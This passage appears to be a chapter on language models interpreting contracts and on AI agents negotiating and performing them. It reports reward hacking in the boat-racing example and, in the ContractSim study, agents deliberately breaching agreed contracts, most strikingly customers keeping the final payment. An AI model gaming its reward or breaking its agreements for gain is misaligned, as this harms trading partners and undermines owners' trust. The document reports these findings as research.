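Checking that the code runs is a poor test of a translation, because a computer could run the faulty loan table without reporting an error. A better test would compare a model's translation with an automaton that lawyers had approved. A program could determine whether the two are equivalent and, if not, find the shortest sequence of events on which they differ. Researchers could then report how many contracts were mistranslated and how much money depended on the mistakes.

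A new contract has no approved version, so the parties could ask two different models to translate it and compare the results in the same way. Matching translations could still be wrong, because the models may share a misreading. But if one translation counts a payment made before the notice and the other does not, the parties can settle that question before they sign.

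## Language models as interpreters of unclear terms

A program can leave a term such as "reasonable efforts" to a human arbitrator, but arbitrators are expensive. A language model can read the contract and both sides' arguments in seconds and return an answer the program can act on.

The model may have to do any of three jobs. Suppose a bottle maker has a supply contract with a tea company:

- **Interpretation** is saying what the words mean, such as whether an email about expected sales counts as a "forecast".
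- **Gap filling** is supplying a missing term, such as who pays for unused bottles when the contract does not cover them.
- **Adjudication** is deciding who wins. It may require interpretation and gap filling, as well as findings about what happened.

Researchers can check a model's reading of a word against a survey of ordinary readers, and they can sometimes check its version of a missing term against the one the parties wrote. In a hard lawsuit, competent judges disagree, so there is no agreed answer to check the model against.

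### Hiding a clause the parties wrote

In 2024, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts, an approach they called generative interpretation. In one of their examples, which Posner and Saran (2026) describe in *Judge AI*, models read "other affiliates" in a royalty agreement to include companies that became affiliates after the signing. Also in 2024, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" while hearing a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline.

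Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, objected that such experiments cannot show that a model is right, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". A plausible answer is weak evidence that the model is right, and even a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing, as would a large, careful survey that asked people buying breakfast cereal how hot the sun is.

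Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created gaps with known answers by hiding a clause in each of three contracts from court records. For each contract, they described a dispute that the hidden clause would settle and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. In one case, a rapper's injury had cancelled a concert, and readers had to say whether his agency still earned its commission. Under the hidden clause, it did, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. The other cases involved a client who settled a claim without telling his lawyers, and a bottle maker that produced extra bottles because its customer had forecast a need for them.

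The 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The 77 law students did slightly better, and the 48 lawyers and judges reached 59%. Six language models averaged 88%, ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The lawyers did worse than the public on the bottle contract, mostly because they assumed that the customer had to pay only for signed orders. That arrangement is common, but these parties had agreed to something else.

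The models did much worse on a follow-up question about the details of the hidden clause. In 84 of 120 runs, they correctly said that the bottle customer had to pay, but they got the price wrong in all 84. The clause let the manufacturer charge either $8,950, the market price, or $6,400 for materials and storage. In 81 runs, the models chose the contract price of $8,516, which appeared elsewhere in the document. A program that relied on these answers would have paid the manufacturer the wrong amount. Across the three contracts, the models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 26% for people.

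### What the models learn from the contract

Arbel and Hoffman also tested how much the models relied on the contract itself, and whether the results held for other deals:

| Test | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three contracts, full text except the hidden clause | 88% |
| Three contracts, title only | 68% |
| Three contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 other contracts | 87% |
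| – hidden clause matches the usual term | 94% |
| – hidden clause departs from the usual term | 60% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the share of the models' advantage over guessing that did not require the contract was

(68 − 25) / (88 − 25) ≈ 68%.

About two thirds of the models' success came from general knowledge of how such deals usually work. For the concert contract, accuracy without the text was barely above chance. For the other two contracts, removing the text made no clear difference.

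The 119 contracts came from company filings with the American securities regulator, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The models were right on 98% of promissory notes but only 61% of indemnification clauses, which say who covers whose losses. Companies filed 112 of the contracts after the training data for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended, and both models did as well on those as on the whole set, so memorization does not explain the results.

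The 60% figure for unusual terms is less certain, because another AI model classified the clauses and the percentages imply that only 22 were unusual. Still, 60% is well above chance, so the models were not simply reproducing standard terms.

A separate test with 145 agreements was less favourable. The models had to say whether a given party should win, so guessing would be right half the time. On disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without the contract, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which corrected a misleading first impression but was still no better than guessing. When the models had to write the missing clause themselves, another model graded 53% of their attempts as correct without the contract and 61% with it.

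### Gaps that never had a clause

A clause that somebody has hidden leaves traces in the rest of the document. The concert contract still contained the words "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission" about a cancellation, which largely answers the question. Prices can also reveal a missing clause. Suppose bottle makers charge 100 if the customer has to pay for unused bottles and 104 if the maker bears that risk. A reader who sees a price of 100 can infer that the missing clause makes the customer pay. If the parties never thought about unused bottles, the price contains no such clue.

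Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the difference but argue that it could make missing terms either easier or harder to guess. People tend to write down what is not obvious, so the terms they leave out may be easier. But people usually settle disputes that have a predictable answer, so the gaps that reach a court may be harder.

How far the results carry over depends on why the contract is silent:

- If the parties agreed on a term but did not write it down, the case closely resembles the experiment.
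- If they never considered the event, a model can predict what similar parties would have agreed. This may work for a late delivery. It would not have worked for a carbon price in a coal contract from 1950, because no similar contract covered one.
- If they left the point open because they disagreed, there is no hidden answer to recover. A model will still name one if someone asks, but the 88% does not measure its accuracy here.

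Arbel and Hoffman accept that their method is of little help with deliberate gaps. A closer test of accidental gaps would use contracts that the parties amended before any dispute arose. Researchers could show a model the original contract, tell it what had happened since, and see whether it predicts the amendment. This test would be imperfect, because an amendment also reflects who had more bargaining power by then.

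*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related danger. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model gives a single meaning to a term that has several legitimate ones, and so bypasses the discussion through which people would have settled its meaning. Human arbitrators also have to choose one meaning, but the paper argues that models do so on a much larger scale, that people tend to treat the models' answers as final, and that there is usually no procedure for appeal.

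When many arbitrators apply a phrase like "reasonable efforts", their rulings differ, and people in the trade can gradually learn which ones work. If thousands of contracts rely on one language model instead, its reading applies to all of them at once, and later models may learn that reading from the rulings. Many companies would welcome uniform rulings because they are easier to predict, but parties who chose a vague term to leave room for later bargaining would lose that room.

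### Different answers to the same question

In *Generative Gap Filling*, differently trained models mostly gave the same answers. Older models gave much less consistent answers to harder questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarised 500 American appeals on which the judges had split and asked three models from late 2024 who should win. They repeated each question 20 times in identical words, with randomness set as low as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

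A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the same considerations. A reader therefore could not have told from the reasons in one answer that another run would contradict it.

These percentages probably do not describe current models. The questions were also harder than those about hidden clauses, since experienced judges had disagreed on every one. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a model may be consistent about an ordinary commercial term but inconsistent about a close case.

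Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five disputed questions to models, each in 2,000 paraphrases, and concluded that the models' judgments were unreliable. Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his results for GPT-4.1. At most 1.8% of the paraphrases reversed the verdict on one question, and at most 3% did on another. On a third question, 2–9% did, and on the last two the verdict was close to 50–50.

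They add that people's answers vary too. In another part of Choi's study, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average answer, and the three models were 20 to 24 points away. But that comparison concerns disagreement between people and does not show how often one person would change her answer if someone rephrased the question.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025), used two examples to show how easily small changes to a prompt can produce the answer a user wants. In a larger experiment that followed, *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues gave 15 models 138 insurance cases and phrased the question in nine ways, such as "is John covered" and "is John not covered". The models gave the same verdict under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 pairings of model and case.

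Some of the phrasings were confusing enough to mislead people, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine phrasings in 68 of the 138 cases.

Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with about 1,300 people who had judged the same cases. With the best phrasing of the question, and a cut-off chosen using the people's own answers, GPT-4 matched the majority 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have matched it 61% of the time. In one case, an artist filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought it covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered".

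A model may also fail to identify a term that needs interpreting. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous, and its answers differed from the court's in four. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but a program that consults an arbitrator only when a model classifies a term as unclear would depend on the accuracy of that classification.

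### Models as judges

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges. The judges decided an appeal by a man convicted of aiding war crimes. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, though sympathy should have made no legal difference.

The human judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant and showed no significant tendency to follow the earlier ruling. GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling regardless of sympathy, as law students had. When that ruling supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with different settings and other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and 12 of these reruns gave results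 closer to the students' than to the judges'.

They take the model's resemblance to students as a sign that it was the worse judge, while acknowledging that no objective standard exists. The inference is weak, because students can apply a rule correctly, and it is weaker still for contracts. The grain merchants whom Lisa Bernstein studied wanted arbitrators to apply the written terms strictly once a relationship had broken down, so a model whose decisions are unaffected by sympathy might suit them well.

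The role in the prompt also mattered. Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account did not make it favour the sympathetic defendant. When Posner and Saran asked it to act as a legal scholar and assess the conviction, it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic. Parties who let a model decide their disputes therefore need to agree on the whole prompt, including the model's role.

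### Choosing the model in advance

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties include a "Choice of Model" clause in their contract. It would name the model, its version and the procedure for asking it about missing or ambiguous terms, much as contracts already name the law that governs them or a dictionary that defines their words. The clause would also have to specify which tools the model may use, because a model with web access could find news about the dispute.

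Naming the model before a dispute stops each side from looking for a favourable one afterwards. Both sides can also run the draft through the model to see how it would fill each gap, which Arbel and Hoffman expect to leave fewer accidental gaps. A gap that remains could mean that both sides liked the model's prediction, or that one side disliked it but did not want to reopen negotiations. Arbel and Hoffman argue that a court should treat these cases differently, but a program would enforce the prediction in both.

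Arbel and Hoffman propose that a clause that names a model but no version should cover later versions, as references to technical standards often do. But a supplier may have invested because the current version interpreted the contract in her favour, and the next version may not. If the clause fixes the version, the company that runs the model may withdraw that version, leaving the program waiting indefinitely for an answer. The parties could avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

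A known model is also easier to exploit. On Choi's most stable question, up to 36 of the 2,000 paraphrases (1.8%) reversed GPT-4.1's verdict. A party who drafts the clause and tests it in private needs to find only one such paraphrase, so a low average rate of reversal offers little protection.

One defence is to ask the question in many wordings and pay automatically only if, say, 95% of the answers agree. This would catch a trick in the question, but not one in the contract or the evidence, which stay the same each time. The number of attempts must also be fixed. Suppose a model favours the supplier in 70% of runs. A customer who may ask three more times after losing has a chance of

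1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

of getting at least one ruling in his favour.

Skilled argument could sway a model as well. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, devised a way to measure this. They had stronger and weaker models argue both sides of 15 cases that had split appeal courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, and tracked how the verdict changed with the model arguing each side. A judge should respond to a good argument, so some change is desirable. But if the verdict depends mostly on which advocate is better, the party who can afford the better model will tend to win.

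### When the ruling moves the money

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's answer as evidence. Each side would disclose its model, prompt and settings, the other side could run its own query, and a judge would explain the result. They do not propose letting the answer trigger a payment. If a program pays as soon as the model answers, nobody can challenge the answer until after the payment.

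Mistakes would fall disproportionately on people with unusual contracts. The results for the 119 contracts imply 90 wrong answers, of which 53 concerned the 22 unusual clauses. A party who had accepted a worse price to get an unusual term would be the most likely to lose that term.

The program could instead hold the money for two weeks and let the loser appeal to a human arbitrator. Suppose an appeal costs 200, the arbitrator is always right, and the parties are arguing over 1,000. If the dispute concerns an unusual term, the model has about a 40% chance of being wrong, so an appeal is worth 400 on average and the loser will pay for it. If the term is standard, the chance is about 6% and an appeal is worth only 60. Most appeals would therefore concern unusual terms, where the model is wrong more often. But if the parties are arguing over 300, even an appeal about an unusual term is worth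 only 120, so the model's mistakes would stand.

Consulting several models helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All six models were wrong on the same five of the 119 contracts, each of which reversed a conventional term. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all six being wrong on even one contract would have been about 1 in 2,000. Six copies of one model would offer even less protection, and so would agreement between the two sides' agents on what a clause means if both agents ran on the same model.

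Agreement among the models is still useful for deciding when to pay automatically. All six models gave the same answer on 89 of the contracts, and that answer was right on 87. A program could pay in those cases and refer the other 30 to a person. In this sample, it would have made two mistakes and avoided three quarters of the arbitrators' fees. This success rate applies only where a right answer exists, and the models might also agree on a question that the parties had deliberately left open, such as who should pay a tax.

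### Cheap rulings and provable facts

Cheaper rulings change which terms are worth writing. In the earlier comparison of rules and standards, a precise rule that cost 500 to draft paid off from the 257th contract on, because judging an event cost 5 under the rule and 200 under the standard. If a model applies the standard for 10, the rule saves only 5 each time the event occurs. Since that happens in one contract in 100, the parties must use the rule in more than 10,000 contracts before it pays off. This assumes that the model applies the standard as well as an arbitrator would.

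However, a model's ruling does not make a fact verifiable, because the model has only the evidence people give it. It could compare the lazy consultant's slides with his old ones and find that he had reused them, when paying a judge to do so might have been too expensive. But it could not discover how carefully he had thought about the client's problem if he left no record. Likewise, it could read the test log for an adapted unit but could not tell from the log alone whether the supplier had tested that unit or another.

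Language models help most when evidence exists but takes a lot of work to read. In Gans's model of monitoring and proof, language models could make it easier for one party to check on the other. They do not remove the need for evidence that only an honest party can produce, and they make convincing documents easier to fake.

The difference also limits how far the accuracy figures apply to self-driving contracts. In the earlier merger example, a seller would invest only if the software was right more than 80% of the time about whether her company had lost value. The models' 88% accuracy does not show that they would meet this requirement, because they were predicting a clause from the text around it, not finding out what had happened to a company.

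## Contracts negotiated and performed by AI agents

An AI agent that buys or sells for a company works under two incomplete contracts. The first is the agreement it reaches with the other party, and the second is the goals and instructions its developers and owner have given it.

### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that assigns a value to each action in each situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared this function to an employer's contract with a worker. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle a few targets that gave points and never finished the race.

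Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers cannot think of every situation, and covering more of them costs time and money. They also do not know how to teach a machine some goals, just as a contract cannot depend on facts that no court can verify. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract for a language model would need the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer.

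An AI system can have a conflict of interest with its designers even though, unlike a worker, it gets its aims from them. The conflict arises whenever the reward function differs from what the designers want, because the system can then score well while leaving them worse off.

The paper's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human mover on the same terms would walk around the vase, although her contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have added what lawyers call an implied term to her contract.

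A general rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, the mover should probably break the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred and believe that breaking it would delay their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems to be able to consult the norms of the community they work in, because no designer could list those norms in advance.

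Today's language models have learned from a great deal of text about such norms and can probably explain why a mover should avoid breaking the vase, but they may not follow a norm when their instructions reward something else.

### Contracts that change an agent's rewards

Some earlier experiments avoided this problem by building the contract into the rewards. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied agents that learn by trial and error to maximise their own reward. One of their games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Player A's reward comes first in each cell:

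| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with −2 when they could have had −1 by cooperating. Suppose they first agree that a player who defects pays the other *f*. If the other player cooperates, defecting now brings 0 − *f*, while cooperating brings −1. If the other player defects, cooperating brings −3 + *f*, while defecting brings −2 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if *f* is more than 1. Christoffersen and colleagues set *f* to 1.5.

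In the general version, one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. Its payments can depend on the state of the game and on everyone's actions. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the whole game and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total reward. But the proposer keeps all the gain, because it offers the others only what they would get by refusing. If more than one agent can make proposals, total reward may fall below the maximum.

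Another of their games has an ambulance stuck behind several cars where two roads merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. If giving way delayed three cars by four steps each and saved the ambulance two steps, the cars would lose 12 in total and the ambulance would gain 200, but no car has a reason to give way unless the ambulance pays. With contracts, the agents earned far more in this game than when each simply learned to maximise its own reward. In most of the games, they also did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents.

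An agent in these games could choose any action, but it could not break a contract because the payments changed its reward automatically. The researchers had also decided what each contract would cover, such as a payment for each piece of rubbish that an agent removed from a river, so the agents only had to settle on an amount. The results therefore show what perfect enforcement can achieve once somebody has found the right kind of term.

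### Code and plain language on the same board

Agents based on language models can write their own contract terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested six models, mostly from 2025, each playing against a copy of itself on the 80 boards of a game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four grid, giving up a red chip for each red square and a blue chip for each blue one. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the neutral squares. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5.

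The players could promise to pay for each other's squares later, but nothing enforced these promises. Without a contract, players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

In other versions of the game, the players could negotiate a binding contract before the first move. For a contract in code, another model turned their conversation into a list of squares, and both players had to approve the list. A program then moved the chips, and a player who did not have a chip it owed scored zero for the game. For a contract in plain language, the other model reread the conversation at every turn and judged whether the contract covered the move.

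On 20 of the boards, each player needed exactly two chips from the other. Both players finished in 79% of games with contracts written as code, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in plain language.

Code and plain-language contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players together needed four, so they had to arrange the rest during play. Players with code contracts proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under plain-language contracts. Players who turned down a deal cited their contract as a reason 74% of the time with code and 94% with plain language. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the plain-language contracts made the models rely too heavily on what they had already agreed.

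The players with code had automatic enforcement, but they also had a short, approved list of squares to consult, while the others had only the record of a conversation. The list may have helped more than the enforcement did. Researchers could separate the two effects by having both players approve a summary in ordinary words and letting the judge apply it.

On another 40 boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. Code raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In one example, the stronger player can earn 70 points without a deal, while the weaker one earns nothing. If the stronger player paid for one square and the weaker player paid for two, they would earn 75 and 65, but the stronger player would gain only by taking a new route across squares of the other colour. In 49% of the contracts on these boards,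 both players paid for the same number of squares, which in this example would leave the stronger player with 70.

CT-Bench has no unforeseen events. The board and the starting chips do not change after the players sign, so a careful player can count its chips and avoid the penalty for being unable to pay. Wyse and colleagues caution that code may work less well when nobody can foresee every outcome.

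### A catering contract with uncertain costs

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents negotiate and perform contracts. In the main version of the test, ContractSim, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. The agents negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. After that, they cannot renegotiate, and no court or program enforces their agreement.

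Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a constraint on joint behaviour. Of all the ways in which the two sides could act, the contract permits those that are very likely to satisfy its terms. Let *C* be 1 if the course of events satisfies the contract and 0 if it does not. A pair of strategies complies if

P(*C* = 1) ≥ 0.95.

Under this definition, a contract is incomplete if it permits several courses of action without specifying which to take, or if events could make its terms impossible to meet.

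In the hardest settings, ingredient prices change, stock spoils, and about a quarter of each order goes missing on average, though the caterer has to pay for all of it. In one of these settings, a tomato costs $2 or $3 with equal probability. A bowl of soup takes one tomato, so it costs the caterer an average of about

2.50 / 0.75 ≈ $3.33,

but it is worth only $3 to the customer. A pizza costs about $8 and is worth $12. Without the uncertainty, the same pizza would cost $4. The two sides can still gain from trading, but they have much less room for mistakes.

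Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated 162 times across all nine pairings of customer and caterer, and reached 159 agreements. In the four settings with little or no uncertainty, every pairing produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the setting with the $3 soup, only three of the nine did. About 24 of the 159 agreements (15.1%) left at least one side worse off than no deal. A simple algorithm that starts with a high demand and gradually lowers it found better contracts, even without revealing its private information.

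None of the agents' contracts had a clause for things going wrong, such as one letting the caterer make up a shortfall later, replace one dish with another or accept a smaller payment. When prompted, the agents added such clauses, but this made the contracts hardly any more complete or easier to keep. The agents therefore seem to have trouble choosing useful clauses as well as including them unprompted.

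To test performance separately, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts themselves and ran 4,860 games. In some of these games, the agent's partner was a program that kept the contract as long as the agent did. As a caterer, Gemini broke the contract with this partner in 16% of games, GPT in 29% and Claude in 42%. As a customer, GPT broke it in 90% of games, usually by keeping the final payment after the last delivery. Its average result was 366.1, about 6.5% higher than the 343.8 achieved by a program that honoured its contracts.

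Breaches remained common even when a caterer could meet the terms with 95% probability, so the contracts were not too hard to keep. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' as deliberate.

Some of the caterers' breaches may have avoided waste. One Claude caterer stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. If it would have spent $3.33 on soup worth $3, stopping saved the two sides money overall. However, under the theory of efficient breach, the caterer must also compensate the customer, and nothing in the game made it do so. A customer who withholds the final payment avoids no waste, because this only moves money from one side to the other.

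The agents had instructions to maximise their own results. When the researchers also told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both instructions, customers earned about as much as the program that honoured its contracts, while caterers earned much less than that program. An owner who gives an agent such instructions therefore bears the financial cost, while the benefit goes to a partner who may not know about the instructions.

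The AI principals studied by Kirshner and colleagues prefer enforceable incentives to trust when they hire other agents. These breaches and the hold-up experiment by Yao and colleagues suggest that the principals may be right to do so.

### What automatic enforcement would change

The two experiments test opposite conditions. CT-Bench has automatic enforcement but no uncertainty, while ContractSim has uncertainty but no enforcement. Together, they suggest what would happen if a program enforced the catering contracts:

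| Failure | Likely effect of code |
|---|---|
| The customer keeps the final payment | Prevents it, if the program holds the money and receives reliable reports of deliveries |
| The caterer stops delivering to save money | Deters it, if the caterer can afford a large enough deposit |
| The caterer loses stock and cannot deliver | Makes it worse, by punishing an honest caterer |
| An agent signs a contract that harms its owner | Makes it worse, by removing the chance to walk away |
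| Agents overlook further deals that they need | May help, if the code comes with a clear list of what it covers |

The deposit is a problem because some caterers in ContractSim start with only $20. Suppose a caterer could save $15 by stopping early, so the program holds the full $20 to deter it. An honest caterer with a 90% chance of keeping the contract, the average for the contracts the agents negotiated, would lose $2 of its deposit on average. With a 55% chance, as in the hardest of the ready-made contracts, it would lose $9. A deposit that stops dishonest caterers could also drive away honest ones.

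A better program would pay for each dish as it arrived, so a caterer who delivered eight dishes out of ten would receive 80% of the price. The agents would not have to invent this clause, because a standard template could include it. Such a template would supply some of the terms that law and custom supply for human contracts.

Payment per dish still gives the caterer a reason to stop when ingredients become expensive. The parties could excuse a caterer that had lost its stock but not one that was merely saving money. But in ContractSim only the caterer can see its stock and the prices it pays, so any judge would need records from the caterer's suppliers to tell the two cases apart.

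### What payment protocols let an agent promise

Companies are already building systems that let agents pay for things. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025, and work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, or digitally signed authorisations. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. In UCP, a related standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

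A user who is present can approve a specific purchase. If she will be away, she signs an open mandate that sets limits, and her agent later signs a closed mandate for a purchase within them. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits she can set, including who may be paid, a range for the amount and a total budget for repeated payments. Ordinary code must check these limits, even if the merchant uses a language model to communicate. The specification treats a shopping agent as a potential attacker, so a merchant does not have to trust the agent's account of what the user wants.

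AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the price, but the standard limits do not include "close to the main stage", so the agent would have to turn this into a list of acceptable tickets for the user to sign. A merchant who is unsure whether an order fits can ask the user to come back and confirm it. The user can then fill the gap herself, if she can be reached.

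The protocol also allows some substitutions. For example, a mandate can allow either red or blue shoes, along with a pair of socks. Developers can also add new kinds of limits if they define an exact test for each one.

A mandate permits an agent to pay but does not oblige it to. A customer's agent could have a mandate to pay a caterer up to $200 in instalments and still withhold the last one. The merchant does make a promise, because its signature on the order signals that it will supply the goods. The receipts record that the checkout and the payment succeeded, but not whether the food arrived or was any good.

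*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides a purchase into four stages: intent, authorisation, payment and fulfilment. Of two competing protocols, AP2 mainly provides evidence of what the user authorised and what the agent paid for, while ACP coordinates an agent's checkout through the merchant's existing payment system. The researchers built proof-of-concept attacks on agent payment protocols and reported them to the developers, so even the authorisation and payment stages are not yet fully secure.

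AP2 is also meant for payments between two agents, but its specification does not cover how to resolve a dispute or how one shopping agent could pass its mandate to another. A company whose purchasing agent hires a second agent would need a separate agreement about what the second agent may do.

Identity protocols add little to what an agent can promise. Yao and colleagues report that more than 150 organisations support the Agent2Agent protocol, in which each agent has a published card listing its identity and capabilities. The card could help a caterer find out who it is dealing with, but it does not commit the agent's owner to paying the final instalment.

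### Who controls an agent and who answers for its breach

An agent often has to work inside its user's account on somebody else's platform, such as an online shop. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether it may do so. They define a delegation right as a user's right to let software act in her account with no powers beyond her own. She can withdraw this permission at any time.

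If the platform decides, it can hold up the user and the agent's developer once they have adapted the agent to the platform. If the user decides, this danger is smaller, but the developer does not bear the full consequences of any harm to others. For example, an agent in a messaging account can read messages from people who never agreed to its presence.

Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met published standards, such as those for security, record-keeping and system load. It could still refuse agents that did not meet them. In an illustrative simulation, platform control wastes 19.5% of the best possible total gain, user control 17.5% and certification 9.5%.

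Certification raises the total gain from 8.78 under platform control to 9.86, but only 0.023 of that increase comes from a lower expected cost of harm. Most of the rest arises because the model uses a single number for investment in the agent's usefulness and safety, so a strict safety standard also forces the developer to build a more useful agent. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. They add that the best standard in the simulation requires more investment than the developer would choose to make, so it might need subsidies or lower access fees.

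For failures, they suggest holding responsible whoever is in the best position to prevent them:

- The developer answers for an agent that exceeds its authority, ignores a user's decision to withdraw permission or fails to keep the required records.
- The user answers for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings.
- The platform answers for blocking certified agents arbitrarily and for careless security.
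- The certifier answers for grossly negligent reviews.

The customer's agent that keeps the final payment is hard to place on this list, because it had authority to handle the payments and its owner told it only to maximise profit. The simplest rule would make the owner pay the caterer, because the owner made the contract through the agent and received the food. If the agent had disobeyed an instruction to honour the contract, the owner could try to recover any further losses from the developer. This rule would give owners a reason to issue such an instruction, since they could no longer keep the profit from a breach.

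A record of the agent's reasoning may show that it planned the breach. The caterer would not need that record to claim an unpaid bill, but it could matter if the caterer alleged fraud. In *Quoine*, the judges asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading software. The owner of a language-model agent may have known nothing about its plan, so a court would have to decide whether the agent's written reasoning counts against the owner.

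None of this helps a caterer who cannot identify the owner, or whose unpaid bill is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. Zhang and Xu suggest that developers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. A caterer could then claim from the insurer or the bond without suing the owner, but would still have to prove that it delivered the food.
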